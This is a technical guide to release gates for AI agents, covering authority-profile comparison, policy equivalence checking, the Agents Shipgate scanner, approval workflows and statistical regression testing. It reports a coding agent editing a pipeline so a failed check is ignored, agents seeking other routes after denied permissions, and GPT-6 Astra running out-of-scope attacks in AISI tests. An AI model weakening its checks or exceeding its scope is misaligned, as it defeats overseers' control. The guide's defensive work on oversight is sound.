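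That is a useful reduction, but it still left 645 questions in 21 months, or about 31 a month. The paper warns that this many questions invite people to approve them without thinking. It leaves a user study of unnecessary questions to future work, so it is unclear how many of the 645 needed a person's review. The check also can't detect new behaviour if a tool's schema stays the same. For example, if the refund tool's owner rewrites its code so that it also emails the customer's details to a partner, the schema may not change.

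### Comparing what access policies allow

Access policies are rules about who may do what to which resource, and two policies can look quite different while allowing exactly the same requests. A structural comparison would report differences between them that have no effect. Here are two invented policies for the support agent's access to ticket files:

```text
Policy P
  allow  read tickets/*   if the request comes from the office network

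Policy Q
  allow  read tickets/*
  deny   read tickets/*   if the request comes from anywhere else
```

This example assumes that a deny rule overrides an allow rule, as in Amazon's cloud. Here t means that a request reads a ticket file, and n means that it comes from the office network. Policy P allows a request when t ∧ n, where ∧ means "and". Policy Q allows requests that read ticket files but denies those from outside the office network, so it allows a request when t ∧ ¬(t ∧ ¬n), where ¬ means "not". This simplifies to t ∧ n, so the policies are equivalent, and replacing one with the other gives the agent no new access.

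A program can do the same for much longer policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an AWS tool that turns each policy into a logical formula. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values could make a formula true. To look for new access, a solver in effect searches for a request that satisfies

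```text
new policy ∧ ¬ old policy
```

which would be a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the new policy adds nothing. This covers every possible request, whereas a test covers only the ones somebody thought to try.

Their main example shows how easily a person could get this wrong. One policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Both seem to protect the answers from students, but the second also lets students read a class roster in the same folder, and lets anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant read the answers.

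Backes and colleagues explain why simpler methods don't work well. Searching a policy's text for suspicious patterns, such as wildcards, ignores how the rules interact, and checking every possible request one at a time quickly becomes impractical. Wildcards make the problem very hard in theory, but in practice Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million policy questions within 160 milliseconds.

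AWS's service for examining permissions, IAM Access Analyzer, includes a check for new access. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documentation, the user supplies an existing policy and an updated one. PASS means the update allows no new access, and FAIL means it might. The response can also identify the policy statement responsible, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example of a change that comparing action names would miss. The old policy lets users start and stop only virtual machines tagged as theirs. The new policy allows the same two actions but omits the ownership condition, so the check returns FAIL. AWS also shows how to run the check in a pipeline whenever a developer proposes a change, and how to compare each proposal with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions. For an agent,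 the approved profile could supply that reference.

A pipeline needs to compare all of an agent's policies together. Suppose a developer replaces Policy Q with Policy P, and the check returns PASS because the two are equivalent on their own. Suppose also that a separate policy lets the agent read tickets from anywhere, but a deny rule in Q blocked that access. P has no deny rule, so the agent gains the access even though the comparison of P and Q was correct. A team can avoid this by combining the rules from all the policies before running the check.

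The same reasoning can apply to an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks each tool request against policies before it reaches the tool. Teams write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that can discount orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. A developer edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This makes the exception smaller, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The comparison program reports that the discount policy has become more permissive and that the refund policy is equivalent to its previous version.

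A gate should stop policies that the program labels "incomparable" as well as those it labels "more permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable. Two sets of policies are incomparable if each allows something that the other doesn't. Version 2 of the support agent would be incomparable as a whole, because it gains refunds and loses the documentation search, so a gate that stopped only "more permissive" policies would let it through.

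Cedar's designers left out features such as loops so that programs could analyse its policies reliably. According to *SymCert*, a paper on checking Cedar policies, the language has a sound and complete translation into a logic that a solver can always decide in principle. A proof from such a solver is much stronger evidence than a clean text comparison, but it covers only what the policies control. It can show that the policies stop the agent from requesting a refund above $500, but not that the refund tool pays out the amount requested. It also doesn't cover a database login that works outside the policy system, which is one reason to calculate data reach separately.

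### When the evidence is insufficient

Sometimes the pipeline can't complete the candidate's profile. A scanner that reads code without running it may find the address of an MCP server but not the server's tools, because the agent fetches the list of tools only when it starts. Other agents download plug-ins or use a database setting to choose a tool's code. Santra and colleagues also exclude code that changes itself after deployment.

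The pipeline could connect to the server and save the list of tools, but the list may depend on who asks and when. AWS's gateway for agents, for example, leaves out any tool that the current policies would always refuse, so a pipeline with a different login from the live agent might get a different list. The pipeline should use an identity with the same permissions as the agent, and record the time and any server version.

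Even then, some entries may remain unknown, and a gate with only "pass" and "fail" has no good way to handle them. Suppose both profiles contain the entry "all tools from the customer-records server". A simple comparison would pass the candidate because the text matches, even if the server had added a tool for deleting customers. Failing every such candidate would also stop many harmless releases, and the failure message would wrongly suggest that the gate had found new authority.

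A separate result, "insufficient evidence", describes the situation accurately and gives the team something to fix. Agents Shipgate has such a result. ThreeMoonsLab says it doesn't prove the agent is unsafe, and advises the team to supply a clearer source, such as an exported list of the server's tools, before rescanning. The scanner reports "unknown" instead when it can't scan the candidate reliably or can't find the version to compare it with.

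Older tools also report what they couldn't analyze separately from what they found. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it can't handle a rule or runs out of time. The sample output in Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* includes a category called UNANALYZED, and capcheck returns one exit code when the set of capabilities has changed and another when the analysis fails.

A developer could still clear the "insufficient evidence" result just by typing out a short list of tools, because the scanner would then have an inventory to read, even if the server offers many more. The inventory becomes much more reliable if other software enforces it while the agent runs. agentguard permits a tool only if the manifest names it, and AWS's gateway blocks every tool call that no policy allows. If the list of permitted tools is fixed and the server adds a tool for deleting customers, the agent can't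 use it through the gateway until someone changes the list. The next comparison would show that change, provided the agent has no other route to the server.

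## Which changes should be blocked, and which should go to a reviewer?

Comparing version 2 of the support agent with its approved profile produced nine lines but did not settle whether to release it. For that, a team has to decide in advance how to handle each kind of difference. The table below gives one simple set of rules. No standard prescribes them, and an organisation would adjust them to its own risks.

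| Outcome | Typical causes | When the release can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No differences, or a loss of authority that can't affect the agent's answers, such as a login without permissions that no tool uses | At once |
| Test | A new model, an edited prompt or a removed tool | After behavioural tests |
| Review | A small widening change, such as a new read-only tool for data the agent may already read; missing evidence | After a named reviewer accepts it |
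| Block | A new data domain, a tool whose effects are hard to undo, a lost safeguard, or anything on the list of prohibited actions | After the team removes the change, or someone with authority over it amends the profile |

A version with several differences gets the strictest outcome that applies to any of them.

The table separates widening changes by how much harm they could do and by who is entitled to accept the risk. Blocking them all would be simpler, but a tool that looks up opening hours would then need the same approval as one that pays out money. A reviewer on the team can accept a new read-only tool if the profile's owner has already agreed to let the team judge such changes, but nobody on the team can accept a new way to spend the finance department's budget.

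When a version goes to a reviewer because the pipeline couldn't list a server's tools, the reviewer should normally send it back, since approving it would mean accepting tools that nobody has seen.

Applied to version 2, the rules give these results:

| Change in version 2 | Outcome | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool and the payment provider's key | Block | Head of finance |
| Email tool sends messages, and no person approves them | Block | Head of customer support |
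| Database login can read invoices and card payments | Block | Owner of the payment data |
| Autonomy tier rises from T2 to T3 or T4 | Block | Head of customer support, once the decisions on refunds and email are known |
| No documentation search | Test | The team, from the test results |
| New model | Test; also review if a different company would process customers' messages | The team, from the test results |

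Version 2 can't go live as it stands, but the team doesn't have to wait for all three managers. It could give the ticket tool a narrower database login, which removes payment records from the comparison. It could also switch to the new model and remove the documentation search once the tests pass. Testing those two changes separately is safer, because either one could make the answers worse. The refund tool and the automatic emails would then wait for a later release.

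### What a block means

A block usually means that nobody has agreed to the change. Clearing it requires a separate amendment to the profile, with the approver's name, the reason and any limits, such as a maximum of $50 per refund for a refund tool. The pipeline then repeats the comparison, and if the candidate has the same limit, the refund tool no longer appears as a difference.

The amendment has to come before the release. If the pipeline updated the profile whenever a version went live, the profile would describe the latest release, and nobody would have approved the changes.

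A few changes should be blocked outright, with no approver able to accept them during a release. These are changes that would break a law or a contract, and changes that would disable the check itself, such as letting the support agent change its own permissions, edit its own profile or switch off its own logs. A flat rule also protects approvers from pressure, because a product manager with a deadline can't persuade the head of finance to approve something the head of finance has no power to approve. The organisation can still change the rule, but only as a policy decision and not to get one version out.

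The list of flat prohibitions should be short, because legitimate work will eventually require something it forbids. The agent's permissions should also enforce the list. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends fixed, system-level controls that prevent the agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt instruction not to use it.

### Agents Shipgate as a working example

ThreeMoonsLab's Agents Shipgate is one of the few available tools that turn this kind of comparison into a verdict. Almost everything known about it comes from its maker. According to ThreeMoonsLab, the scanner reads tool definitions, configuration and source code for about ten frameworks and formats, including MCP. It doesn't run the agent, call its tools, use a language model or connect to any server by default.

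Shipgate's *FAQ* says that the scanner rates tools by fixed rules, based on the type of web request, any labels the MCP server provides, and keywords in the tool's name, description and permissions. Teams can correct a rating by hand. Because the rules are fixed, the same input always gives the same result, and a reviewer can trace it to a rule. However, relying on keywords might give too low a rating to a refund tool with the name "adjust_balance" and a vague description.

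The scanner's release decision is "passed", "review required", "insufficient evidence" or "blocked". These are close to the outcomes in the table above, except that there is no "test", because the scanner never runs the agent and so can't assess its behaviour. The scanner also gives a separate verdict on whether developers can merge a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues can review first.

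In the refund demonstration, the scanner returns "blocked" with 2 blockers and 16 review items. Both blockers concern safeguards missing from the refund tool. The review items include a refund amount with no maximum, a wildcard that could cover any tool on an MCP server, and an email tool that overlaps with a prohibited action and has no matching confirmation rule. Under the table above, the email tool would also be a reason to block the release.

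The demonstration shows what the output looks like, but the scanner's maker wrote the example, so it is weak evidence of how the scanner would do on someone else's agent. Shipgate's *What's in a release-readiness report?* covers a scan of an agent that Anthropic published as a coding example. The agent has three tools, which look up a customer, look up an order and cancel an order. The scan produced 13 findings, more than four per tool, which is a lot to read with every release.

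In the default advisory mode, the demonstration prints "blocked" but still exits with a success code. Strict mode, by default, fails only on unsuppressed critical findings. These include the two blockers, but the team must lower the threshold to include the 14 findings rated "high". ThreeMoonsLab also supplies a stricter pipeline configuration that stops every version the scanner does not clear to merge without human review.

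#### Why a baseline of accepted findings isn't an approved profile

Teams that adopt the scanner for an existing agent may get a long list of old findings on the first day. Shipgate recommends starting in advisory mode, correcting false alarms, saving the remaining findings as a baseline, and then switching to strict mode, which then fails only for new findings.

This is a practical way to introduce a gate, but the baseline only lists known problems that no longer stop a release. An approved profile lists what someone has agreed the agent may do. Suppose the support agent could already issue refunds without approval when the team installed the scanner. The missing approval rule goes into the baseline, and strict mode doesn't block later versions for it, even though the head of finance doesn't know the refund tool exists.

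ThreeMoonsLab calls the baseline's findings "reviewed", but the documented command needs only a configuration file and a place to save the result, so a developer can run it without reviewing anything. Accepted findings can still lead to the scanner's "human review required" verdict. Still, a team would be wise to give each one an owner, a reason and an end date, and to write the approved profile from scratch instead of deriving it from the baseline.

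There seems to be no independent evaluation of Agents Shipgate, and few people seem to have been in a position to write one. In July 2026, Three Moons Lab's GitHub page showed 105 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 3 forks (copies) for the scanner. Its false positive and false negative rates are unknown.

### Who may approve a change

Someone other than the author should approve a change. Authors already believe in their own changes, and requiring a second person also makes it harder for someone with a stolen account to give the agent new powers. A developer who has a coding agent write the change still counts as its author.

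Every data domain needs a named owner who decides which agents can access it. The head of customer support is responsible for the support agent, but shouldn't be able to grant it access to payment records, because then anyone in charge of an agent could get another department's data without that department's approval. Actions need owners too, so a change that would let the agent issue refunds goes to the head of finance.

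Separately approved changes can combine to create a new risk. The owner of the payment data might accept that the agent reads invoices, and the head of customer support might accept that it sends email. The resulting agent reads messages from strangers, can see payment records and can email those records out without supervision. Neither approver would notice this from their own line of the comparison, so one person has to approve the version as a whole after the separate decisions.

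*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* shows how formal review can get. It is part of a framework for financial firms, published on a personal GitHub account, and is not an official standard. In its less strict zone, a business owner and a manager approve the move to live use within three working days. The stricter zone also requires approval from a change board, the compliance department and, for customer-facing agents, the legal department, and allows five to ten days. The framework calls for a permanent record of each approver's identity, decision and comments.

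### Why an agent can't amend the profile it is checked against

The pipeline should read both the last approved profile and the gate's own instructions from a protected location that the author of a change can't edit alone. Otherwise, a developer could add the refund tool and, in the same pull request, add refunds to the approved profile. The pipeline would then compare the new agent with the new profile, find no difference and pass it.

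Several other files need the same protection. Shipgate's *Review AI-generated agent PRs by capability, not by line count* lists the scanner's settings, policy files, baselines, waivers, suppressed findings, the pipeline job that runs the scanner, and the instructions for coding agents. An edit to any of these can let through a change that the gate would otherwise block. Code-hosting services usually let a team require a named owner's approval for changes to particular files, so this takes little work to set up.

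Coding agents make the problem more pressing. If a developer tells one to make the pipeline pass, the easiest solution may be a one-line edit that makes the pipeline ignore the failed check. Shipgate gives an example in which Claude does this to the rule about missing approval policies. The coding agent wouldn't need any bad intent, because the edit does what the developer asked. But after that edit, a pass no longer shows whether the agent being checked has gained authority.

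Agents do edit these kinds of files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 8,031 pull requests by coding agents that touched configuration files. Pipeline configuration made up 3.25% of the agents' changes, and developers merged about 68% of the pull requests that contained such changes, compared with 72% of the others. Developers therefore accept agents' changes to the pipeline nearly as readily as their other work, though the figures don't show how many of the edits weakened a check.

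ThreeMoonsLab's suggested instructions tell coding agents never to remove the scanner or weaken the rules to get a pass. These instructions are worth including, but they are only a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. A coding agent should have its own account that cannot approve changes or merge edits to protected files. If it uses the developer's account, the log will show the developer approving changes that only the agent has looked at.

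A coding agent can still draft an amendment to the profile and explain why the new version needs it. Similarly, Shipgate lets agents fix mechanical problems such as missing file paths, but requires people to approve broad permissions, exceptions and changes to the gate.

### Exceptions and emergencies

An exception lets a version go live with a problem that the organisation intends to fix. For example, the owner of the payment data might let version 2 use the broader database login for two weeks while the database team creates a narrower one. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* includes approvals like this, with conditions such as finishing a bias test within seven days.

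Every exception should have an end date, or it will become permanent. The gate can block a release whose exception has expired, but it runs only when someone releases a new version. If nobody does, the old version keeps its broad login indefinitely. It is safer to make the login expire on the same date as the exception.

Many emergencies don't need an exception. If customers discover how to claim the same refund twice, the team can switch off the refund tool or go back to the previous approved version. Both reduce the agent's authority, so neither has to wait for an approver. Going back works only if the team has kept the earlier version and practised restoring it, which *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* requires before live use.

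An emergency is harder to handle when the agent needs more authority. During a long outage, a company might want the agent to send notices to thousands of customers without a person checking each one. One senior person could approve this for a day or two, and the usual approvers could review the decision afterwards. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* sends critical business needs to the head of IT or the head of information security for a same-day answer. If nobody who can approve the release is reachable, the release should wait. IMDA recommends the same default for an agent's individual actions when human supervisors are unreachable.

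### Do reviewers actually look?

Sending a change to a person helps only if the person thinks about it, and the history of permission warnings for consumers isn't encouraging.

Chrome's rule for extension updates resembles a release gate. If an update needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. This ensures that the user is asked, but they may accept without considering the request.

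In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether a similar list worked on phones. Before installing an app, Android users saw the permissions it requested and could accept all of them or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. Just 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

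A release reviewer is in a better position than those Android users because reviewing is part of the job and the reviewer sees only what has changed. However, the Android lists were short too, and people skipped them because they wanted the app. A reviewer whose colleagues are waiting for a release has a similar incentive to skip the list of changes. Still, 20% of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. A minority did use the information, which is a reason to send each question to the one person likely to care about the answer.

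People who use coding agents seem to react to permission requests much as phone users did. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of requests an agent can make in one session.

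People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found watching the work more useful than answering every question about it.

#### What happens when the workload grows

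A release gate needs a person's decision far less often than a coding agent does, so code review is probably the closer comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI.

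The company reached its target after ten months, when each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled most of the extra work by approving pull requests without comment.

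He et al. found no sign that this had suddenly damaged the code. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, and developers weren't especially likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. This is some reassurance about bugs, but not about changes that give an agent unapproved authority, since developers have little reason to reverse a change that adds an unapproved refund tool if the tool works.

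That company may be unusual, since it had an explicit target and unlimited access to AI tools, but reviewers elsewhere report similar problems. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. About 35% of those who answered the question said that at least half the time, they didn't review as thoroughly as they wanted. One interviewee said of colleagues, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

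Most of the developers in that survey already used AI to help with reviews, and many thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it didn't find it any easier to keep up with the volume. These are self-reports from the 9% of developers who responded, so they can't show what AI review would do for a given team. A more promising result for release gates is that 71% said their reviews had moved towards bigger questions such as intent and design, which would include whether an agent should issue refunds.

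*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. It found that pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely than others to get a formal review from someone other than the author, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

#### Habit, or justified trust?

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by coding agents. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in their first tenth of reviews and 42.4% in their last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects went down over the period.

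The agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule this out. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. That is weak support, since better code would also need fewer comments.

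For a release gate, it may not matter much which explanation is right. Even well-earned trust in an agent's code is a poor reason to approve a change that adds authority. A coding agent's first 50 flawless changes show that it writes good code, but its 51st could still give the support agent access to card payments that nobody wants it to have.

None of these studies measured how well people judge a short list of changes to an agent's authority. No published experiment seems to have done so either, though it would be fairly easy to give reviewers a mix of acceptable and unacceptable changes and count their mistakes.

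### How to spot rubber-stamping

IMDA suggests that organisations regularly audit their human oversight, mainly by measuring override rate and response time. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or modify what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean that they approve everything. The response time is how long they take over a review, and a short time may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These measures are meant for approving an agent's actions, but they also apply to approving its releases.

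Both measures need careful interpretation. A low override rate can also mean that the proposals are good, and a release gate may produce too few decisions to tell. If the head of finance approves all ten requests in a quarter, the long-run rejection rate for such requests could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Response time should be measured from when the reviewer opens a request, not from when it is submitted. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. The extra time was probably spent in a queue, but a company that measured from submission would have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more careful.

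Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Rotation suits ordinary reviews, but not decisions that belong to a specific owner, such as the head of finance. For those decisions, an organisation could occasionally submit a test request that the owner should refuse, such as one to let the agent issue unlimited refunds, and check whether they refuse it. The team would have to make sure that an approved test request could never reach the live agent.

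### What a reviewer should see

IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and clear about the risk, without long logs or raw data. Requests should also describe what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its reports to requests that showed the user a command but not its effect on their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

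Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, adds an explanation in plain language when it proposes a complicated command. For a database backup, the explanation says where the copy will go and that the original will stay unchanged. A release gate could do the same for the refund tool:

```text
Agent:      support-assistant, version 2
Change:     can pay refunds to customers; version 1 could not
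Effect:     money leaves the company and is hard to recover
Limit:      none
Approval:   no person checks a refund before payment
Exposure:   the agent reads messages from strangers
Author:     payments team, with a coding agent
Purpose:    faster refunds for late deliveries
Decision:   refuse / approve with limits / approve as it is
Reason:     (required)
```

The head of finance can understand this request without reading any code. It leaves out the new model and the documentation search, which aren't the finance department's concern, but it should link to the full comparison. It includes an "exposure" line because the risk of a refund tool depends on who can influence the agent, and the tool's own description wouldn't include that.

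IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. This takes a minute or two, which is acceptable for a few requests a month but would quickly become a formality for several a day. IMDA also suggests letting reviewers edit a complex proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For example, the head of finance may be happy with refunds of up to $50 for late deliveries, but with only "yes" and "no" on the form, they would have to choose between unlimited refunds and none.

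## How can a gate detect changed behaviour when tools and data access stay the same?

If the support agent's only change is a switch from example-model-a to example-model-b, the profile comparison shows only a new model name. The gate then needs a behavioural regression test, in which the team runs both versions repeatedly on the same tasks. An edited prompt needs the same test. So does a hosted model that its provider changes without a release, but no pipeline step would trigger the test in that case.

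A new model can behave very differently with the same access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

One line in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own report on those tests, describes a repeat of the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct, with the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" added to the prompt. The most serious actions then occurred in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the rates in normal use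 should be lower. Still, a developer who deletes a line like that while tidying a prompt could cause the opposite change, and the only change in the profile would be a new hash.

Regression tests usually check for a decline, but an improvement can also be a problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, so a real one might be harder to break into. But if an agent has a browser or a command line, its tests should include tasks it ought to fail or refuse. A new version that starts to succeed at them should go to a reviewer, even if its ordinary scores have gone up.

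### Why one run proves little

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the old version of the support agent answers 90% of tickets correctly and the new version answers 80%. If the team runs each version once, there is a 72% chance that both will succeed and an 18% chance that only the new version will fail. There is also an 8% chance that only the old version will fail, which would make the worse version look better. Even ten runs aren't enough, because the new version would get all ten right about 11% of the time.

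*AgentAssay* gives a standard formula for the number of runs each version needs:

```text
n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)]
    ÷ (p_old − p_new)²
```

Here p_old and p_new are the two success rates. The false-alarm rate the team will accept determines z₁, which is 1.645 for a 5% rate if the test checks only for a decline. The test's power, the chance that it detects a real decline, determines z₂, which is 0.842 for 80% power. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 155 runs. Variants of the formula give 157 or 158, so the team needs about 157 runs of each agent version.

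The number depends mostly on the size of the change:

| Change to detect | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 60% | about 23 |
| Success falls from 90% to 75% | about 77 |
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | about 155 |
| Success falls from 90% to 85% | about 540 |
| Serious errors rise from 1% to 2% | about 1,800 |

A team can therefore catch a disastrous model change with few runs, but detecting small declines and rare errors takes far more runs than most teams would want to pay for.

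Tests can also miss rare errors. An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So after 300 clean runs, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At 2,000 tickets a day, that could still mean 20 serious errors a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

One bad run is enough to show that an agent can behave badly. If a test log shows the new version sending a customer someone else's address, the team knows there is a problem without calculating anything.

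These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real work. A team that uses the same ten tickets for all three hundred runs learns little about how the agent handles other tickets. *AgentAssay* also warns that some providers store and reuse answers to identical requests, so the team may be counting one answer many times.

### How AgentAssay reaches a verdict

*AgentAssay*, a March 2026 preprint by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, is the most detailed proposal for using such statistics in a release gate. Its tests can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

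For one version, the test compares a success threshold with a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

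The comparison of two versions works a little differently:

```text
fail:          the decline is statistically significant
               and is at least as large as a chosen minimum
pass:          the decline isn't significant,
               and the test had enough runs to catch a real one
inconclusive:  anything else
```

Without the second condition for a pass, a team could pass almost any version by testing it five times, since five runs will rarely show a significant decline.

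The preprint says that with enough runs, if a version has declined by the chosen minimum, this rule will fail it with a probability at least equal to the chosen power. That appears to be a mistake. Suppose the minimum and the true decline are both 10 points. The measured decline will be smaller than 10 points about half the time, and the rule can't return "fail" in those cases. With about 157 runs of each version, the verdict would be "fail" roughly 50% of the time, "inconclusive" 30% and "pass" 20%. A team could get the "fail" rate back to 80% by setting the minimum at 5 points while still doing enough runs to detect a 10-point decline.

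The gate combines these verdicts with a coverage score. It blocks a version that fails any scenario, and it sends a version that passes every scenario to manual review if its coverage is too low.

Coverage combines five measures of how much of the agent the tests exercised: the tools it called, the sequences of actions it took, the states it reached, the extreme values it gave its tools, and the models it ran on. If the tests never made the support agent search the documentation, they would cover two of its three tools. Nobody knows how many action sequences are possible, so *AgentAssay* estimates the total using the number of sequences that appeared only once or twice. If the tests produced 20 different sequences, eight of them once and four of them twice, the estimate is 20 + 8² ÷ (2 × 4), or 28, and sequence coverage is 20 out of 28, or 71%.

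The overall score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes it zero. This stops a team from hiding a complete gap behind good scores elsewhere. But a high score doesn't mean the agent did well, because a tool counts as covered once the agent has called it, even if the agent used it badly.

#### The gate's settings

A team chooses seven settings: the acceptable rate of false alarms, the acceptable rate of missed declines, the smallest decline that matters, the success threshold, the minimum coverage, and limits on runs and time. For a typical pipeline, *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 runs per scenario and says this gives adequate power to detect declines of 15 percentage points or more. That seems optimistic for comparing two versions, because with 30 runs of each, the test would catch a drop from 90% to 75% a little less than half the time.

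Adding scenarios makes false alarms more likely. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false alarm rate for each, an unchanged agent would fail at least one about 92% of the time. *AgentAssay* uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more scenarios. With 50, the strongest result must be significant at the 0.1% level instead of 5%, so detecting a 10-point decline in a single scenario takes about 390 runs of each version.

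Alternatively, the team could pool all the scenarios and compare overall success rates, which takes far fewer runs than testing each one separately. But a 10-point decline in one scenario out of 50 changes the overall rate by only 0.2 points, so the pooled test would almost certainly miss the decline. A sensible compromise is to test a few important scenarios separately and pool the rest.

### What the AgentAssay experiments show

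Cost is the main obstacle to this kind of testing. *AgentAssay* estimates that one run of a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A gate can save money by stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear. A sequential test keeps a running score, which moves towards "pass" after each success and towards "fail" after each failure, and stops when the score crosses a limit. If the test has to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, a failure moves the score about six times as far as a success. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time needs about 52 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs would need against the same threshold. AISI's open-source tool optstop is based on a similar idea.

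The experiments used five models and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. They took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. The main experiment compared five ways of testing, and repeated each one 25 times for ten combinations of model and task:

| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | none | 0% |
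| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 86% |
| The same, with an adjusted number of runs | 20.3 | $0.058 | 79.7% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored records | 0 | $0 | 100% | 94% |

A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. Comparing fingerprints can reveal changes that do not show up in the pass rate. For example, the support agent might start opening six tickets for every one it answers and still answer correctly.

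The gap between 86% and 0% doesn't show that fingerprints catch harmful changes. The agents succeeded in every run, so there was no decline for the first two methods to find. Bhardwaj didn't deliberately make any agent worse, and leaves that experiment for a later version of the paper. It is also unclear what differed between the runs the fingerprint test compared. If nothing did, 86% would be its false alarm rate. The preprint's text also gives different figures for the same results, including 79% instead of 86% and 98% instead of 94%.

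The savings have similar problems. When every run succeeds, a sequential test always stops at the same point, so it took 22 runs every time. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more. The 100% saving comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs, and the preprint says these can't show whether a new version has got worse, because the new version hasn't run yet. Stored records can replace new runs of the old version, which would halve the number of runs in a comparison.

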